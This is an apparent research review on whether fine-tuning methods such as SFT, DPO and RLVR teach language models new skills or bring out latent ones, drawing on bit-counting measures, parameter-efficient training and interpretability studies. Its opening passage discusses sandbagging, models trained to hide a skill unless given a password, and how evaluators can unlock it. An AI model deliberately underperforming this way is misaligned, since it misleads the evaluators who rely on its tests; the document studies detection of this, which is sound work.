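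*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds circuit breaking to a password lock. Circuit breaking trains the model's internal representations, as well as its outputs, to differ when the password is missing. Supplying the first words of the response can still recover part of the hidden skill without any training.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of unlocking such models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models, so an evaluator who had tried only prompting and steering would have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't program.

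### Is a locked skill like a naturally latent one?

A password-locked model needs only a simple internal rule to answer well when the password is present and badly otherwise. Ordinary models may fail for more complicated reasons. For example, the SFT model used the right method only some of the time on the GSM8K problem about a bag of chips. To fix this, training may have to make many separate choices more reliable rather than change a single rule.

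Greenblatt and colleagues describe two other differences. They trained the strong behaviour specifically for the task, so it may be much easier to elicit than a skill that a model picked up incidentally in pretraining. The locked model's weak answers also imitate good ones, which gives reinforcement learning more partial successes to build on. They conclude that their results are less informative about ordinary failures than about models that deliberately perform badly.

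Password locks may be too easy a test, even for deliberate failures. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that they may be easier to undo than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals or its reasoning about the situation.

In a variation closer to a natural case, the researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. The model had never seen a correct answer in the Spanish form, but a few examples were enough for it to give correct answers. Many ordinary models are also better in some languages than others, so training in one form could plausibly bring out skills that a model usually shows only in another.

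Locked models are therefore an easy case of elicitation. If a single demonstration produces a broad skill in an ordinary model, the skill was almost certainly latent, but a skill that takes thousands of demonstrations could still be latent and just harder to bring out.

### Changing very few parameters

Eliciting a skill that a model already has should require only a small change to its weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests this by training only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny share of the billions in a typical model.

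At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is far too little for a new body of mathematical knowledge. However, the comparison starts from pretrained models, which often lose marks for badly formed answers, so better formatting may account for some of the first half of the gap.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They adapted a common method called LoRA, which leaves a model's weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each. Their version, TinyLoRA, builds the correction for a weight matrix W from fixed parts:

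W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions, while the matrices P are random. Training changes only the numbers v, which many layers can share. Changing one of these numbers adjusts many weights at once in a preset way.

With 13 such numbers (26 bytes), GRPO raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. With 120, the score reached 95%. Twenty-six bytes could specify only about 14 of the medical identifiers described earlier. The rewards contained much more information. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four answers each give 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards, but the final update could store only 208 bits of that information.

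The size of the gain depends heavily on the test set-up. In another table in the same paper, the model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raises its score to only 91.8%. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to finish or format answers. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, which raised it to 55.2%.

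Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. This fits elicitation well, but there are reasons not to read the number of parameters as a measure of how much the model learned:

- SFT with 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K, and SFT in general needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than GRPO did to perform as well. The model and the skill were the same, so the difference came from the training method. Morris and colleagues think that SFT spends capacity on copying irrelevant details of the example solutions, while rewards pick out what matters.
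- Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.
- Smaller models needed more parameters. In Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti's *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, LoRA with a low-rank correction consistently failed to improve reasoning in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, although even that correction has far more than 13 parameters.

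A small update is therefore good evidence of elicitation, but the need for a large one is weak evidence of teaching.

### Twenty-nine examples

Measuring training by the number of examples gives similar results. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), SFT on just 29 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 substantially improved the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of R1's solutions.

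The smaller models evidently learned something about how R1 writes, but this didn't help them solve problems. The larger model could use the same style, probably because it already had most of the skills that long solutions require. Another training run supports this explanation, since a version of LoRA that trained only 0.03% as many parameters also greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's advantage was therefore not just that it had more parameters to train.

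But 29 examples can contain a lot of information. R1's solutions often run to thousands of tokens and may include habits, such as checking earlier steps, that the starting model rarely showed. Counting examples gives such a solution the same weight as a one-letter answer. A better measure would count how much information each example contains that the model didn't already have.

### Measuring what training adds in bits

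Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much training adds. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and a list of questions, and one wants to send the other the correct answers, or labels. They can use the model's predictions to shorten the message. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit and one with 12.5% takes 3 bits. After each label, both people train their copies on it in the same way. If the model is learning something general, later labels take fewer bits.

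The excess description length (EDL) is the total cost of the labels minus what the same number of new labels would cost with the final model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode label i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of labels, and L is the average number of bits per label that the final model needs on unseen test questions. Suppose four labels take 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and L is 0.4. The total is 5 bits, and four new labels would take 1.6 bits with the final model, so the EDL is 3.4 bits. The first label accounts for 2.6 of these, so one example provided most of the information the model needed.

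If the labels are random, a model can memorise them but will be no better at predicting new ones. The two parts of the formula are then equal on average, so the EDL is about zero. The measure thus counts only learning that carries over to new questions. It can be negative if training makes the model worse.

### How eliciting and teaching differ

Suppose two models begin with a loss of 3 bits per label and end at 0.4. The first already has the skill, and its loss follows the example above and then stays at 0.4. The second has to learn several ideas before any of them helps, so its loss stays at 3 bits until it has trained on 100 labels, then drops to 0.4.

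| Labels in training | Skill already present: EDL | EDL per label | Skill absent: EDL | EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.03 | 260 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 3.4 | 0.02 | 260 | 1.3 |

After 200 labels, the two models perform equally well, but the second has absorbed about 76 times as much information. EDL per label falls steadily for the first model but rises and then falls for the second. Donoway and colleagues expect the same two patterns in real training, with less abrupt changes.

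The companion paper *Bits That Count* (2026) reports these patterns in several families of language models, on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and instruction-following. When a model already had a capability, a few bits of information from a single example often elicited much of its maximum performance. Teaching a new capability to a similar level took orders of magnitude more information.

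In one of these experiments, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, and then measured its EDL on a related task. They report that this earlier training changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different tasks, because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill.

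EDL can still be misleading. A model improves quickly at first as it learns the expected answer format, so a short training run may look like elicitation even if the model would later have to learn the skill itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only answer tokens. EDL also gives little weight to rare skills. If a new skill reduces the loss by 5 bits per label but applies to only 1% of test questions, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. The result also depends on the training method and settings, so comparisons between models have to keep these the same.

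A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit on average, although one passage in Donoway and colleagues' paper implies otherwise. They argue that a single label can provide many bits because it may rule out many possible rules at once. This happens only when the label is very surprising. If just one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then seeing "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits. But "yes" appears only once in 1,024 times, and the label provides about 0.01 bits on average.

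### From labels to preference pairs

These measures assume that each question comes with a correct label. Donoway and colleagues write that applying them to preference optimisation and reinforcement learning would need "additional development". The closest work on preferences is Won, Lee and colleagues' *Differential Information* (2025), which studies the information needed to turn the starting model's output probabilities into those of a target model. They find that changes spread over many possible outputs matter for following instructions, while more concentrated changes help with questions that require knowledge. These findings don't show whether the model could already do the task before training.

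The most obvious way to extend EDL would be to treat the preference as the label. DPO predicts which output in each pair a rater would prefer, so its loss, converted to bits, is the number of bits needed to encode that label. Suppose encoding the labels for 1,000 pairs takes an average of 0.7 bits each, measured just before the model trains on each pair, and encoding labels for new pairs takes an average of 0.6 bits after training. The EDL would then be 1,000 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 100 bits.

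But this number would be hard to interpret. DPO measures every change relative to the starting model, so at the start the loss on each label is exactly 1 bit, even if the model already assigns the chosen output a thousand times the probability of the rejected one. The first few labels therefore can't show what the model could already do, as they can in ordinary SFT. We could use the model's unadjusted probabilities instead, but these tend to favour shorter outputs.

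A second problem is that predicting preferences is a different skill from solving problems. In Gee and colleagues' experiment, training on pairs of quick and slow programs improved correctness even though both programs in each pair passed the tests. The EDL of those labels would measure how well the model had learned to tell quick programs from slow ones, but not whether it could already write correct programs. It would also leave out any new methods in the text of off-policy outputs.

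Measuring the models before and after DPO may work better than trying to measure the preference pairs. The program-length measure from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, described earlier, suits this because it doesn't depend on how a model was trained. With the pretrained Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many, so the measured length depends heavily on the target score.

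The published comparison covers only models after pretraining and after all later training, which also included the GSM8K training data. Researchers could apply the same method to a model just before and just after DPO. If a very short program lets the earlier model match the later one, DPO probably made an existing skill easier to use. If they find only long programs, the result is less clear, because a shorter one may exist.

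EDL could also help as currently defined. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the SFT model that a DPO run starts from, each on a different number of worked solutions to the kinds of problem DPO helps with. If a handful of solutions produced most of DPO's gain, and EDL per label fell from the start, the model probably already had the skill. Repeating the procedure on a password-locked skill, which the model already has, and on a set of arbitrary facts, which it has to learn, would show what the results look like in each case.

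## Changes inside the network

A model's outputs before and after training often don't show whether a skill is new, so some researchers compare its weights and internal activity instead. In the best-studied case, DPO made a model less toxic but left the parts that produce toxic text almost intact. Studies of reinforcement learning mostly find that it reuses mechanisms already in the starting model, while training on another model's solutions seems to change the model's internals more. Some evidence suggests that DPO can also produce a new internal mechanism, though only for one unusual task.

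Most language models pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while neurons respond to patterns in the stream. Each neuron has two lists of weights, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the key vector with the stream to get an activation, then adds the value vector, multiplied by this activation, to the stream. The stream after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

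### How far the weights move

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Starting from the SFT versions of Tülu 3, DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95% in the 70-billion-parameter model. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models they examined. They think the main reason is that preference optimisation and reinforcement learning usually train on outputs the model was already fairly likely to produce, which requires less change.

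A repeat of one DPO run trained only the weights that had changed the first time. It produced almost exactly the same model, which averaged 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3% for the original run.

The size of the change in a model's weights is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed, so these results don't show that DPO adds little. The remaining 19% of Tülu's weights is about 1.5 billion numbers, and the changes affect nearly every layer. Small changes can also add up. If 10,000 weights each raise a token's score by 0.0002, the score rises by 2, which is enough to raise the token's probability from 50% to 88% against a single rival. Morris and colleagues gained about four points on GSM8K by training a single number. The size of the change also doesn't show whether the starting model could already produce the new behaviour.

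### Toxic text in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, on the model's last layer to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. It correctly classified 94% of the comments held back for testing.

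The probe's weights define a direction in the network's activity. From the model's roughly 98,000 neurons, the researchers selected 128 whose value vectors point the same way. The strongest of these made swear words and insults more likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting one of these value vectors from the last layer lowered the score to 0.305.

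The researchers built the preference pairs using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen output was GPT-2's own greedy continuation, and the rejected output was a continuation they steered towards toxic text with the probe. They made 24,576 pairs, but training levelled off after about 6,000. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

The weights had barely changed, and the toxic value vectors were practically the same, but their neurons were now less active. Tiny changes across many earlier neurons had shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. Most of these earlier neurons were almost inactive, which in GPT-2 means a slightly negative activation. With an activation of −0.1, for example, a change of −1 in a value vector adds 0.1 to the stream.

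Lee and colleagues then undid the effect without any training. They multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons more sensitive, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text instead of removing it. The experiment shows that the neurons could still produce such text, but it is weaker evidence that DPO works by silencing them, because the same change might make any model more toxic.

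### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the silencing explanation more directly. In four models before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by silencing these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

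The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts spread across the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. When the researchers set only the first group to its post-DPO activations, toxicity fell more than under DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two. The drop was this large partly because the selection left out every neuron that DPO had made more toxic.

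Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by not using the DPO models' activations. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity according to the probe. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, although one measure of text quality fell slightly. The result also shows that many very small changes inside a network can add up to a large change in behaviour.

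Both studies find that DPO leaves the machinery for toxic text in place, and they disagree mainly about how the trained model avoids using it. But suppressing a behaviour is different from gaining one. GPT-2 could already write harmless text, and it wrote all the chosen continuations, so training only had to make such text more common. A model that fails a programming problem may not already be able to write a working solution. We would need a similar analysis of a code model before applying the toxicity result to programming.

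### Arithmetic mistakes during RLVR

Probes can also track a skill as training proceeds. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct from a single RLVR run. From the first version to the last, pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 test used 128 problems, so that gain is only about three problems.

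They then planted a mistake in an early step of correct solutions by adding 3 to a number, swapping one operation for another or changing the size of the result, and the model continued from there. They trained probes to detect these mistakes from the model's activity at a later step. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random faulty solution higher than a random correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

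For the mistakes that added 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 versions, with no clear trend. The other two types of mistake gave similarly flat results. To check that the method could detect changes, Bangera and Gupta trained another probe to distinguish early versions of the model from late ones. It reached 0.93 at the final answer but was close to chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed the distribution of final outputs but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors.

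This fits elicitation, but the experiment could have missed important changes. The earliest version had already been through 200 steps of RLVR, and when Yue and colleagues trained a larger model, most of the gain at pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. There was also little room for improvement. With more training examples, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.93 at the same layer and 0.98 at an earlier one, so the model already represented these mistakes very clearly. The higher scores also show that AUROC depends on both the model and how well the researchers train the probe.

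A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect. These probes were trained to detect planted arithmetic errors, so they would have missed improvements in how the model chooses a method or plans a solution. They also cannot show whether the model uses the information they detect. For example, a model might represent mistakes equally clearly throughout training but become more likely to correct them.

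### Learning when to use a reasoning step

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models can already perform the steps that reasoning models use. They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories according to the model's internal activity. Each category corresponds to a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. They then trained a vector for each category. Adding this vector to the base model's internal activity makes the model more likely to write that type of step.

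They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model runs alongside. When the two models' top choices for the next token differ, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's activity to select a category and adds the matching vector to the base model, which still chooses the token. The table shows results for four of the nine pairs of models on MATH500, in per cent.

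| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

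Averaged over three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning and 8% for the four distilled ones. (The paper gives 11% for SFT, a figure that seems to include a model that went through both kinds of training.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but picking categories at random recovered only 20% to 28%, and using random vectors made the base model perform worse.

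The high recovery is good evidence that the base models could already perform many of these steps. However, the hybrid still relies on the reasoning model for guidance, as in the earlier experiment that swapped in a tuned model's tokens. Some of the gain may also come from tidier answers. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower on GSM8K than the 7-billion one, which suggests that it lost marks for reasons other than its mathematics. The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. Distillation may have taught the models new steps, or the vectors may have been a poor way to reproduce its effects, as the researchers acknowledge.

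Knowing when to use each step can also be a new ability. Someone who can compare and swap two numbers can perform every step needed to sort a list, but still has to learn a procedure for sorting. Training can therefore count as teaching even if the base model could already perform every step, as with the combined skills in the earlier experiments on reinforcement learning.

### Looking for new circuits

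A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) gives an early example of training that improved an existing circuit. Fine-tuning the base model Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at tracking things described in a text, such as what a box contains. The paper found that the same circuit did this tracking before and after training, and that the gain came mainly from improvement in one part of it.

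Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report larger changes. They looked for attention heads that belonged to a model's circuit for mathematics problems only after training. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written solutions with SFT, many such heads appeared, about half of them within 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training. Turning off about ten of them brought the benchmark scores close to zero. GRPO on the same data added far fewer heads, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. With Llama-3.2-1B, which is weaker at mathematics, GRPO eventually added many more. How much reinforcement learning changes a circuit may therefore depend on what the starting model can do.

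These heads were not entirely new, because the base model had the same heads with slightly different weights. A head joins the circuit when its estimated importance passes a cutoff, so a modest increase can make it look new. Turning heads off gave mixed results. In a distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters, turning off the heads that appeared during training lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Turning off heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced all of the smaller model's scores to zero, so a collapse doesn't show that the missing heads specialise in reasoning.

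Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared DPO with other methods by estimating how strongly each connection between a model's components affected its solutions. On MATH problems, GRPO increased the average strength by 4% to 19% in a DeepSeek model, depending on how much of each solution they analysed. In the one model trained with DPO, the change ranged from −4% to +2%. But they analysed only problems that the model solved both before and after training, so they could not have found a circuit needed only for newly solved problems.

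### Detecting an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that DPO builds new mechanisms. Researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The base version of Gemma 3 27B answered yes about 40% of the time, whether or not they had injected anything. The post-DPO version of OLMo 3.1 32B was the first of that model's published versions to detect some injections with almost no false alarms.

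To find out what made the difference, the researchers trained the SFT version of OLMo on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Further training of the SFT model | Difference |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on the chosen outputs | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 |

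DPO also worked when the researchers applied it directly to the base model, with a difference of +8.4, so the contrast between better and worse outputs seems essential. The preference pairs probably did not teach detection directly, since *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models never undergo concept injection in training. The mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

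*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the instruction-tuned Gemma's detection of injected vectors to two groups of internal features. One group normally pushes the model to answer "No". The other responds to the injected vector and suppresses the first, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Resetting the most important "No" features to their normal levels during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, the main "No" feature responded much more weakly to injections. The paper takes this as evidence that later training developed the mechanism rather than merely eliciting an existing one.

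This is good evidence that DPO can produce behaviour that isn't in its training pairs, but it doesn't show whether the circuit behind that behaviour was new. The stage-by-stage results come from OLMo and the detailed circuit from Gemma, so neither alone shows that DPO built the circuit. Injections also affected the SFT version of OLMo, which answered yes less often with an injection than without one. DPO may have connected an existing signal to the right answer.

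Later training had also left much of Gemma's ability hidden. At a lower injection strength, removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the model's activity improved detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts outside the vector's training data. Training the same kind of vector for the base model would be a useful test. If the vector made the base model detect injections reliably, most of the mechanism was probably there before any fine-tuning. If it failed where DPO succeeded, the case for a new mechanism would be much stronger.
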